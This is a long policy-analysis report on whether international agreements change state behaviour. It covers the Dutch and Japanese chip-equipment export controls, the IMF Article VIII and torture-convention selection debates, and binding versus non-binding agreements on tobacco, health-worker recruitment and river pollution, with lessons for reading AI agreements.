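The Kenyan and Pakistani results support the objection that voters also blame the government that signed the agreement. The blame explanation could still hold if a small shift in opinion decides a close election, or if a government has a better excuse because its predecessor signed. The Kenyan experiment found a small shift, but it disappeared after the opposition replied, and the experiment did not test inherited commitments. The argument that a leader needs to win over only a few legislators supports a different explanation, that agreements help by tipping the balance.

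### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The closest AI case concerns the machines that make the advanced chips used to train the most capable AI models. Chip factories rely on a few companies for this equipment, most of them American, Dutch or Japanese. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It also leads the market for older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can still produce fairly advanced chips.

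ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew a licence to export one, after lobbying by the first Trump administration. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China. These companies complained that foreign competitors could take their business, and American officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules.

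Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023. None of the governments published a text, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said the subject was too sensitive to say much about. The Netherlands and Japan then each acted under their own laws. Both required companies to obtain export licences but did not announce a ban.

| | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
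| Announced | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| In effect | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Legal form | Ministerial regulation, under EU export rules | Ministerial ordinance, under the foreign trade act |
| Equipment | More advanced immersion DUV machines and some equipment for depositing materials on chips | 23 types, covering several stages of production |
| Public reason | National and international security | Preventing military use of advanced technology |

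The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in January that the Netherlands would not simply sign up to American rules. In a March letter to parliament, she presented the controls as the result of a Dutch security assessment. The government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve the country's technological lead. The letter did not mention China or ASML, and in it she promised industry that the measure would be as precise as possible. ASML said it did not expect a material effect on its financial forecasts.

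Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, likewise said that he had no particular country in mind and expected a limited effect on Japanese companies. But under the licensing rules, exports to 42 countries and territories qualified for a simpler procedure, and China was not among them.

Governments usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 member states. The members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and exchange information about exports. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member decides on its own licences. Even so, a minister can tell an exporter that its foreign competitors face controls on the same goods. But the members change the lists by consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group was unlikely to agree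 on strict new chip controls, so the Netherlands and Japan could not rely on it to deflect blame for them.

The controls have since grown. In October 2023 the United States claimed the right to require licenses for some sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. The Netherlands began requiring its own licenses for the same two models in September 2024, and added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. When the United States extended its rules on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with equivalent controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

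The cost to ASML was slow to appear. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, because ASML was filling earlier orders and Chinese customers were buying older machines that were still available. In October 2025 ASML warned that its sales to China would fall significantly in 2026.

### Blame, alliance pressure or security

Dutch and Japanese ministers presented the chip-equipment controls as largely their own decision, which suggests they were not trying to shift blame to Washington. Both governments could impose the controls by ministerial order, so they did not need American help to get past a parliamentary veto.

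They may not have had much public blame to deflect either. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), writing about bank rescues, argue that a government can shift blame only if the public blames it. The equipment controls mostly affected a few companies, and few voters could have noticed a direct cost.

Openly blaming the United States would also have been risky. Both countries depend on it for their defence. EU export rules allow a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, to control goods that are not on the common list. A Dutch minister who cited American pressure as the real reason would therefore have weakened the legal case. As in Nigeria, a government that appears to obey a foreign power may also lose support at home.

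Staying silent may still have helped Dutch ministers with industry. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American-led restrictions were becoming more economically motivated and harder to justify on security grounds. The ministers therefore escaped some of the company's criticism without having to blame Washington themselves. There is no public evidence that they planned this.

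Alliance pressure explains the timing better. The Netherlands and Japan acted within months of the American controls, after direct talks. The United States could also threaten to apply its own law to foreign machines with American parts. If it applied that law, ASML would lose the sales anyway and the Dutch government would lose control over the licences. The Dutch decision of September 2024 fits this explanation, because it returned licensing of the two older models to The Hague.

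Dutch and Japanese officials also had their own security concerns. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had stolen technical data. In April the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to the Netherlands' economic security. The new Dutch coalition that took office in 2024 extended the controls, and Japan kept its controls under two later prime ministers. But American pressure continued throughout, so this does not prove that either country would have acted alone.

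American pressure probably determined when the two governments acted and how far they went, while their own concerns about China made them more willing. Blame deflection has the least support of the three explanations, but it cannot be ruled out, because the internal records are closed and Shagari's officials privately wanted the conditions he rejected in public.

### Which legal form gives the best excuse

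A public treaty would have given Dutch ministers a stronger excuse than the unpublished understanding of January 2023. They could have shown ASML the clause that required the controls and told parliament that refusing would break international law. Ministers cannot prove that an unpublished understanding leaves them no choice. They can quote a voluntary declaration, but opponents can answer that the government is free to ignore it.

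But a treaty would have created more problems for the two governments. It would normally have needed parliamentary approval, which the ministerial orders did not, and its list of machines would have been harder to update as technology changed. A public agreement against China would also have been a clearer target for retaliation. Even without one, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, three days after the Netherlands published its regulation. An unpublished understanding let each government choose its own list and deny that it was following Washington.

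An international agreement can give a government a good excuse even if it isn't legally binding. Lacalle's IMF programme was not a treaty, but it gave him leverage because its terms were public and legislators could see the possible consequences of refusing. A treaty that nobody enforces might have helped him less.

The Dutch government now has a somewhat better excuse than it had in 2023. An updated EU control list took effect in November 2025 and covers several types of chip-making equipment, including items on which the Wassenaar members had failed to reach consensus. For goods on that list, the licence requirement comes from a published EU regulation that binds every member state. But Dutch officials still decide on each application, and Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl's findings suggest that governments have trouble blaming the EU for decisions their own officials make.

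## Do treaties change behaviour or attract willing states? Currency rules and the torture convention

The Netherlands might have restricted its chip-equipment exports without American pressure, and the EU had regulated AI companies before it joined the Council of Europe's convention. In the 1990s two groups of scholars agreed that governments mostly keep their treaties, but disagreed about how strongly this suggests that treaties change behaviour.

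### Why governments mostly comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally mean to keep their treaties. They concede that no statistic could prove this, since nobody can say how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is reasonable because officials save effort by following an established rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again, governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and governments usually feel some obligation to obey the law.

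On this view, few lapses are deliberate. The treaty's text may be ambiguous, the state may lack money or trained staff, or the required change may take years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires states to report how much they consume. Four years later, only about half the members had fully complied. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to American speed limits, which the police enforce only against drivers who go well over. They would deal with most lapses through clearer rules, assistance and persuasion, an approach now known as the managerial view. They make an exception for human rights treaties, which they think some governments joined without seriously intending to comply.

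Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance is high because governments mostly choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before, simply because it plays easier pieces. A compliance rate therefore means little unless one also knows the treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

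Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut them, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. The threat that the other country will restore its tariff deters cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. In their numerical example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

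They found support in a case that managerial scholars had used to support their own view. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but tankers discharged several times the legal limit, and sometimes more than thirty times. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for a tank more easily than for a discharge in mid-ocean, which fits the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

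The two sides also disagree about shallow treaties, which Chayes and Chayes see as a sensible start. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, members first had to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and within three years agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues answer that most of the early reductions came before ratification, so the treaty recorded what producers were already willing to do. They expect deeper agreements to need stronger penalties, although they acknowledge that new technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement has.

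A high compliance rate cannot settle this argument, because both sides expect governments to comply with a shallow treaty.

### How a treaty with no effect can look effective

Comparing members with non-members does not show whether a treaty changes behaviour either. Imagine 100 states, 50 willing to follow a rule and 50 reluctant. Willing states follow it 90% of the time and reluctant ones 20% of the time, whether or not they have joined the treaty. Most willing states join and most reluctant ones stay out.

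| | States that join | Of these, comply | States that stay out | Of these, behave as required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willing | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Reluctant | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 38 (76%) | 50 | 17 (34%) |

The treaty has not changed behaviour, even though parties follow the rule more than twice as often as non-parties. The whole 42-percentage-point gap is a selection effect. A researcher who knew which states were willing could compare parties with equally willing non-parties and would find no difference in either row. But willingness is hard to observe, and governments have reasons to misrepresent it.

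Now suppose the treaty does change how the reluctant states that join behave, raising their compliance from 20% to 60%. Six of the ten would comply instead of two, and the rate for all parties would rise from 76% to 84%. The gap between parties and non-parties would grow only from 42 percentage points to 50, so a large effect on a few members is easy to miss in the overall figures.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

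The most careful attempt to separate a treaty's effect on behaviour from its tendency to attract willing states concerns foreign currency. Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty forbids governments from restricting payments for current transactions, such as imports, interest and travel. If an importer owes dollars to a foreign supplier, the authorities must let it obtain them. Governments may still control capital flows. A government running out of foreign currency will often want to ration it, so the rule is most inconvenient when a country is in trouble.

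Countries can join the IMF without accepting Article VIII, but once they accept it they cannot withdraw their acceptance. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a member had only a 50% chance of accepting within 31 years. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and seldom punishes violations. Simmons argued that investors and traders enforce the rule. Acceptance gives them a clear standard for judging a government, which will look unreliable if it then imposes restrictions.

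If she is right, governments should watch their economic competitors, and they do. When the share of a region's countries that had accepted Article VIII rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the others accepted it rose by about 31%. Governments already bound by the rule were more likely to break it when their neighbours did. Those with a reputation for the rule of law at home were less likely to break it, while being a democracy made no detectable difference.

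Compliance varied widely. Thirty-eight members had never broken the rule by 1997, though some had accepted it only recently. Britain had restrictions in five of the 31 years Simmons studied, Costa Rica in 17 and the Dominican Republic in all 31.

The raw difference between the two groups of countries is large. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year.

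| | Observations | With restrictions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound by Article VIII | 1,354 | 350 | 26% |
| Not bound | 1,746 | 1,326 | 76% |

Simmons used regression to adjust for economic conditions that might explain this, including growth, reserves and the balance of payments. Countries bound by Article VIII were still up to 27% less likely to restrict payments, according to *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005), which reanalysed the data.

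Von Stein found that among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they accepted it. During those four years, once she adjusted for economic conditions, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. The IMF's procedure helps to explain the timing, since its staff usually urge a government to remove its restrictions before suggesting that it accept Article VIII.

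The treaty could still have caused the reforms if governments removed their restrictions early because they planned to accept the rule and wanted a good reputation by then. Von Stein thinks this unlikely, partly because countries were more likely to impose restrictions in later years than in the year they accepted the rule. The countries that eventually accepted had also behaved differently from the rest long before they did so. Her evidence makes the explanation less plausible, but some governments may still have reformed in order to qualify.

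She then tried to allow for motives that nobody can measure, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. She first predicted each country's chance of accepting Article VIII from its measured conditions. Some countries accepted despite a low predicted chance, which suggests that they had an unmeasured motive. If those countries also restrict payments less than their economic conditions predict, the same motive probably explains both.

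Among countries bound by Article VIII, von Stein found a correlation of −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the unmeasured reasons for accepting it and those for restricting payments. For the other countries the correlation was −0.34, which could be due to chance. After adjusting for these reasons, she concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that selection was a real problem, but argued that a treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them. The reluctant members in the imaginary treaty show why evidence that a treaty attracts willing states is not evidence that it fails to constrain. Simmons and Hopkins also objected to von Stein's method for relying on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured motives are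 distributed. They attributed most of the difference between her estimate and Simmons's to the choice of statistical model, and little of it to selection.

They instead used matching, keeping observations of bound and unbound countries that were similar in their measured conditions and discarding those without a good counterpart. Because the remaining groups were already alike, the result depended less on which model they then applied. They again found a statistically significant effect, close in size to Simmons's original estimate.

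However, matching cannot fully answer von Stein's objection. Two countries may have the same growth and reserves while only one has a government determined to keep its markets open, and matching on economic data cannot reveal that difference. Her method addresses such hidden differences, but it relies on assumptions about them that nobody can check. The fall in restrictions before acceptance is strong evidence of selection. The size of the treaty's own effect remains uncertain, somewhere between very little and roughly what Simmons first reported.

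### Why governments that torture join the torture convention

By contrast, many of the governments that joined the UN Convention against Torture went on torturing. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in 1984, it entered into force in 1987, and more than 170 states are now parties. They must prevent torture and make it a crime. If a suspected torturer is on their territory, they must either extradite the person or submit the case to their own prosecutors, even if the torture took place abroad. A committee of experts reviews the parties' reports but cannot penalise them. Traders also don't abandon a country over police brutality, as they might if it refused to release foreign currency.

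In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the lawyer Oona Hathaway studied torture and four other subjects in 166 countries over almost forty years. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But when she adjusted for influences such as democracy and wealth, ratification was often associated with a worse record.

Hathaway suggested that ratification can replace reform. Ratifying lets a government declare its support for human rights, and where monitoring is weak, foreign critics may reward the declaration by easing their pressure without checking how prisoners are treated. Her figures could also have a simpler explanation. If torturing governments were more likely to join in the first place, parties would look worse than expected.

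In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland found that dictatorships that torture more are also more likely to join the torture convention. He attributed this to how dictators share power. Where a dictator tolerates no other party, people know that dissent is dangerous and few attempt it, so the regime has less occasion to torture. A dictatorship with several legal parties allows some opposition. Some critics go further than the regime permits and are tortured, but the opposition is also strong enough to demand concessions, and joining the convention is a fairly small one. Multiparty dictatorships therefore tend both to torture more and to join more often, without the treaty causing the torture.

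James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011) proposed a harsher explanation in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* A dictator who joins and continues to torture is more likely to be prosecuted if he loses power, so he has a stronger reason to hold on to it by any means. A dictator who expected to lose power soon would not take that risk, so the opposition can infer from his joining that he will fight to keep it. Some opponents then give up.

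Hollyer and Rosendorff found that authoritarian governments that signed the torture convention stayed in power longer and faced less opposition than those that did not. This fits their theory better than Vreeland's, in which signing is a concession to the opposition. But a dictator who was already secure would have less to fear from signing, so his security may be a cause of signing rather than a result of it.

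Augusto Pinochet's arrest shows that the risk of prosecution is real. Chile ratified the convention in September 1988, while he was still its dictator. Ten years later the British police arrested him in London at Spain's request. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1999 that he could be extradited for torture committed after 8 December 1988, by which date Chile, Spain and Britain had all ratified. The British government eventually sent him home because of his health. The ratification did him little good as a signal of strength, since days later he lost the referendum that would have given him another eight years in office.

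### Where courts and activists make a difference

If other governments seldom enforce the torture convention, any effect probably comes from within the country that ratified it. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons described three ways a treaty can have such an effect. Ratification can force a government to take up an issue it would have ignored. Lawyers can cite the treaty in court. Activists can hold the government to its promise, which makes it easier to recruit supporters.

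All of this requires citizens who have something to gain and some freedom to act. Stable democracies usually have less torture to eliminate, while judges and campaigners can achieve little in a stable dictatorship. Simmons therefore expected the convention to matter most in countries between these extremes, especially those moving towards democracy. In her statistical analysis, torture tended to decline in such countries after ratification, but she found no clear improvement in stable democracies or dictatorships.

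To deal with selection, she looked for influences on joining that should not affect torture directly, such as how difficult a country's constitution makes ratification. Suppose two governments are equally keen on a treaty, but only one needs a two-thirds vote in parliament. If the government that can ratify more easily later has less torture, keenness cannot explain the difference. The method fails if the constitutional rule is connected with torture, for instance because countries that require large majorities also have stronger courts.

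Israel, one of the countries she examined closely, shows how hard it is to isolate a treaty's contribution. It ratified the convention in 1991. Human rights groups challenged the security service's interrogation methods, and in 1999 the Supreme Court prohibited several of them, including violent shaking and painful positions. The judges referred to international law, but they ruled against the methods mainly because no Israeli statute authorised them. They also left open the possibility that interrogators facing prosecution could plead necessity. Campaigners and judges changed the rules, but they might have done so without the convention.

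Even so, Simmons's account is close to what supporters of the European Convention on Human Rights hoped for in 1950, when they too relied on domestic judges and voters.

### How stricter reporting distorts the record

Most of these studies measure torture using annual reports by the US State Department or Amnesty International. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that both organisations have become stricter. They have better sources than in the 1970s, look in more places, and count more kinds of ill-treatment as abuse.

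Suppose a country's police beat the same number of prisoners in 1985 and 2005. The 1985 report mentions only deaths in custody, while the 2005 report includes the beatings. A researcher who turns both reports into scores will conclude that the country's treatment of prisoners has worsened. If the country joined the torture convention in 1995, the treaty will appear to have done harm. This problem also affects averages across countries, because the number of parties has grown over time, so more of the observations of parties come from later years, when reporting was stricter.

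Fariss combined the annual scores with records of particular events, such as mass killings, which researchers compiled afterwards and could revise as new evidence appeared. He assumed that the standard behind those records had stayed roughly constant, and used them to estimate how much the standard behind the annual reports had changed. On his corrected measure, human rights had improved since about 1980, and the association between ratifying the torture convention and respect for human rights was positive rather than negative.

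In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the correction. They argued that the improvement depends heavily on the records of mass killings, which have become rarer. A government may stop massacring its opponents and still torture them in police stations. If they are right, part of what Fariss treats as stricter reporting may be a real lack of progress on torture.

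His results nevertheless weaken the claim that ratification makes governments behave worse, since a plausible change in the measure reverses the sign of the result. They do not prove that the convention reduces torture, because better-behaved governments may be more likely to join it. The evidence of a treaty effect is somewhat stronger for the currency rule than for the torture convention. The same difference appears in a synthesis of 224 studies of treaties.

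### Reading a list of signatories to an AI agreement

The number of governments that sign an AI agreement is a poor guide to its effect. Most of them may already regulate AI as the text requires, like the countries that had lifted their currency restrictions before accepting Article VIII. It is more useful to look at what each government was doing several years before it signed. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, a comparison starting at the September 2024 signing would start too late, because a government could have changed its laws during the negotiations, either because of the talks or for reasons of its own.

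When a government that uses AI to watch its opponents signs a treaty, that doesn't show it plans to stop. It may want to satisfy critics at home or abroad, as some of the dictatorships that joined the torture convention probably did. Ratification is one useful sign, but several of those dictatorships ratified too. It matters more whether anyone in the country can use the treaty against the government. For example, a citizen refused a benefit by an automated system needs a court that will hear the case and, in many countries, a domestic law that gives effect to the treaty.

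The best evidence of an agreement's effect would therefore come from reluctant signatories with independent courts and active campaigners. If such a government changed a policy it had previously defended, and similar governments outside the agreement did not, the agreement would be a plausible cause. This test isn't possible when only willing governments join, even if they all comply fully.

Researchers will also need a way of measuring AI harm that does not change when a government joins. Suppose a country signs an agreement that requires companies to report serious AI incidents. It may record 50 incidents in the year before the rule takes effect and 200 in the year after, only because companies have started reporting them. It would then look more dangerous than a country that collects no reports, even if its companies had become more careful.

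## Binding and non-binding agreements compared: tobacco, health workers and water pollution

The IMF's currency rule and the torture convention are both legally binding, so research on them cannot show how much difference the legal form makes. Governments could have made the same promises in a non-binding declaration. Political scientists have explained why governments prefer one form to the other, but they have found it harder to show that the choice changes what governments do.

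### Why governments choose one form over the other

Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments often avoid treaties because they may want to hide a promise from the public, bypass a ratification vote, stay free to change the terms, or reach a deal quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey. A treaty would have taken too long and exposed the concession to the Senate. Lipson also thought the word "binding" was partly misleading, since no world government enforces treaties. In his view, a treaty is credible mainly because a government publicly stakes its reputation on it.

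In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal measured an agreement's legal strength by obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation is how far governments let a court or other outside body interpret and apply the rules. They called an agreement that is strong on all three "hard law" and anything weaker "soft law". By this definition, the Council of Europe's AI convention is fairly soft even though it is a treaty, because its duties are general and it has no court.

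Hard law makes promises more believable and helps to settle later disputes, but it takes longer to negotiate and leaves governments less freedom. Soft law suits governments that don't yet know how burdensome a rule will be, because they can try the rule and tighten it later. They did this with trade in dangerous chemicals. From 1989 a voluntary procedure let importing countries refuse certain pesticides and industrial chemicals, and in 2004 the Rotterdam Convention made the procedure compulsory for its members.

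In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala rejected the term "soft law", arguing that a text either creates legal obligations or does not. He treated an agreement's legal form, depth and monitoring as separate choices, and argued that governments often trade one for another. When campaigners and legislators press for a treaty, governments agree to one but make it shallow or leave out serious monitoring, even though a non-binding pledge might have required more of them.

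The usual example of a non-binding agreement on water pollution comes from the North Sea. In 1987 ministers from the surrounding countries pledged to cut the nutrients flowing into its vulnerable areas by about half between 1985 and 1995, well beyond what existing treaties required. Most of the countries roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. However, governments may promise more in a non-binding pledge simply because breaking it has milder consequences than breaking a treaty.

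According to Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, governments judge one another more harshly for breaking a treaty than for breaking a political promise. A treaty also tends to influence civil servants' routines more, gives domestic campaigners more support, and can give courts something to apply.

| | Binding agreement | Non-binding agreement |
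| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Parliaments usually have to approve it, and it needs enough ratifications to take effect | Takes effect once governments endorse it |
| Participation | Some governments sign but never ratify | Governments can join even if their parliaments would refuse a treaty |
| Ambition | Governments may weaken the text for fear of breaching it | Governments may promise more, because a breach costs less |
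| Credibility | A breach damages a government's reputation for keeping the law, and courts may be able to act | Depends on publicity and political pressure |
| Exit | Usually requires formal notice and a waiting period | Possible at any time |

These differences can be small in practice. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for a voluntary code on recruiting health workers in 2004 and adopted it six years later. They negotiated the WHO's binding tobacco convention in four years, from 1999 to 2003, and it took effect in 2005. The convention has 181 parties, so a treaty can be popular if governments do not find it too demanding.

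### The tobacco convention

The tobacco convention promotes measures such as advertising bans, health warnings and higher taxes. Because nearly every country has joined, researchers cannot easily compare members with non-members. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) instead compares cigarette consumption before and after 2003. It uses figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that together account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption.

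Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so simply comparing consumption before and after the treaty would have made the treaty look effective. The researchers therefore used an interrupted time series analysis, which tests whether a trend changes at a particular date. If annual consumption fell by 10 cigarettes per person each year both before and after a treaty, it would be lower afterwards, but the treaty would not have sped up the decline. If the annual fall grew to 15 and then 20 after the treaty, the treaty might be the reason.

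Worldwide, the researchers found no significant change in the rate of decline. Europe was the only region where the decline sped up. They reached much the same result when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country.

They used a second method to predict each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Global consumption was within the predicted range.

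Hoffman and colleagues suggest several reasons for this split. Countries joining the EU had to adopt strict tobacco rules, while rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in Asia. Tobacco companies may also have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the convention may have reduced smoking in some countries and increased it in others, with little net effect on the global figure.

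These results are consistent with earlier studies, which found that the measures in the convention reduce smoking where governments carry them out fully. But many poorer countries have struggled to do so, and the convention has no penalties for members that don't. The data also leave out loose and chewing tobacco, and ten years may be too short to see the full effect.

The convention also helped Uruguay defend its tobacco-control rules, a benefit that consumption figures don't measure. The tobacco company Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge the country's large health warnings and its limit of one version per cigarette brand. Uruguay won in 2016, and according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the convention was of paramount importance in its defence. A voluntary code might have carried less weight with the tribunal.

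### The code on recruiting health workers

Rich countries fill many medical posts with people trained in poorer ones. The WHO's voluntary code of May 2010 discourages active recruitment from countries with critical shortages of health workers and encourages every country to train and keep enough staff of its own.

Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, surveyed people who worked on recruitment or health staffing in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States four years after the code's adoption. Of the 393 people they approached, only 44 replied. Eighteen of these said they were largely unaware of the code. Twenty-one knew of no changes it was likely to bring about, while four expected some. Most respondents reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code, as had those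 in a similar survey eleven months after its adoption.

The survey's low response rate is a serious weakness, and it measured what people had noticed rather than how many health workers moved. Still, migration figures show little sign of success. In 2013 the number of doctors from sub-Saharan Africa practising in the United States was growing by 5.4% a year. It might have grown faster without the code, but nobody has shown that.

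Britain's experience suggests that penalties matter more than whether a code is binding under international law, although some respondents blamed the code's voluntary status. In 2001 the British government introduced its own code, which told National Health Service (NHS) employers not to recruit actively from low-income countries. An agency that broke it could lose the right to supply staff to the NHS, the country's largest employer. The share of new doctors who had trained abroad fell from 74.7% in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007. Tam and colleagues warn that other influences on migration may explain much of this fall.

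### Water quality in European rivers

Rivers allow a closer comparison, because European governments have used both binding and non-binding agreements to address the same problem. A country upstream saves money by releasing untreated sewage, and its neighbour downstream gets the dirty water. Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, studied 39 rivers near where they cross a border, focusing on 1990 to 2007. They compared 15 binding agreements with nine non-binding ones, and both with rivers that had no agreement.

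They measured pollution by biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down sewage and other organic waste. A higher figure means dirtier water. They compared each stretch of river with its own past, adjusting for changes that affected all rivers in a given year and for water flow, temperature, population, income, democracy, trade and EU membership.

Binding agreements reduced organic pollution in rivers by about 26%, an estimate converted from the study's logarithmic scale. Non-binding agreements had no detectable effect.

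Köppel and Sprinz then accounted for precision and delegation, counting monitoring and dispute settlement procedures as delegation. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages, with ranges for statistical uncertainty at the 95% level.

| Type of agreement | Estimated change in pollution, compared with no agreement | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding, high precision and delegation | −30% | −47% to −6% |
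| Binding, low precision and delegation | −17% | −38% to +12% |
| Non-binding, high precision and delegation | −12% | −38% to +25% |
| Non-binding, low precision and delegation | −4% | −22% to +19% |

Only the first estimate is clearly different from zero. The order of the estimates fits Köppel and Sprinz's conclusion that binding agreements with high precision and delegation work best. But the ranges overlap too much for these figures alone to show that such an agreement works better than an equally precise non-binding one.

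The result for the strongest type of agreement, which is binding with high precision and delegation, also depends on the Danube basin, because the data contain no such agreements outside it. Many countries along the Danube were leaving communism in the 1990s, and polluting factories closed. The study adjusts for national income, but that may not fully capture the closures. In another check, the researchers lost nearly half their observations when they added data on sewage treatment plants, and the strongest type of agreement then appeared to make the water much dirtier. They attribute this result to the lost observations.

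The river data may be biased, because governments decide where to take samples. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2014), in *Biases in International Environmental Datasets*, investigated whether politics and economics distort the European monitoring network that supplied the data. For example, if a new agreement led a government to monitor more of a river's polluted stretches, the river could seem to get worse while it was improving.

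Some separate evidence supports the importance of precision. In *Do Regional Environmental Agreements*, Conte Grand used worldwide data from 1979 to 1990 and found that more specific water treaties had a larger effect on the quality of international rivers.

None of the three main studies isolates the effect of legal form. The tobacco convention and the recruitment code each lack a counterpart of the other legal form that addresses the same problem. Comparing them with each other would mix the effect of legal form with the differences between smoking and migration, and between the measures used, which were cigarette sales and the opinions of 44 people. The river study compares agreements on the same problem, but governments chose which form to use. The comparison would overstate the effect of binding agreements if governments signed treaties mainly where they already planned to build treatment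 plants, and understate it if they saved treaties for the rivers that were hardest to clean.

### Whether voters punish a breach

Researchers can randomly choose which voters hear about a treaty, though not which governments it binds. Michael Tomz did this in *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs* (2008). People were more likely to oppose a policy if they learned that it would violate international law, partly because they were concerned about their country's reputation.

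Stephen Chaudoin found a narrower effect in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), a survey experiment on American trade restrictions. Learning that a restriction would break an international agreement mainly affected people without strong views on trade, and hardly changed the minds of those who already favoured or opposed restrictions. An agreement may therefore do little to help a government resist an organised lobby, whose members already have strong views.

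These experiments suggest that some voters dislike broken commitments, but they don't show whether voters dislike a broken treaty more than a broken pledge. To test this, researchers would have to describe the same broken promise as a treaty to one group and as a pledge to another.

Dustin Tingley and Tomz studied non-binding promises more directly in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). They examined Americans' views of the Paris Agreement, whose national emissions targets are not legally binding. Criticism from foreign governments increased public support for compliance, so voters can respond to a commitment even if it is not fully binding. But a government that had partly kept its promise could weaken this effect by defending its record.

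In all these experiments, the researchers told participants about the commitment. Outside a survey, many voters never learn that their government has broken a commitment, and governments usually deny having done so.

### The synthesis of 224 studies

The largest review of the evidence covers only treaties, so it cannot compare them with non-binding agreements. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. They could pool the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis. The 82 studies contained 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

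The studies measured different outcomes, from child labour to trade, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If one study found that a treaty reduced pollution by 4%, with a standard error of two percentage points, the Z-statistic would be 2. If a larger study found the same reduction with a standard error of one point, it would be 4. A high Z-statistic therefore means that an effect is easy to distinguish from chance, but not necessarily that it is large.

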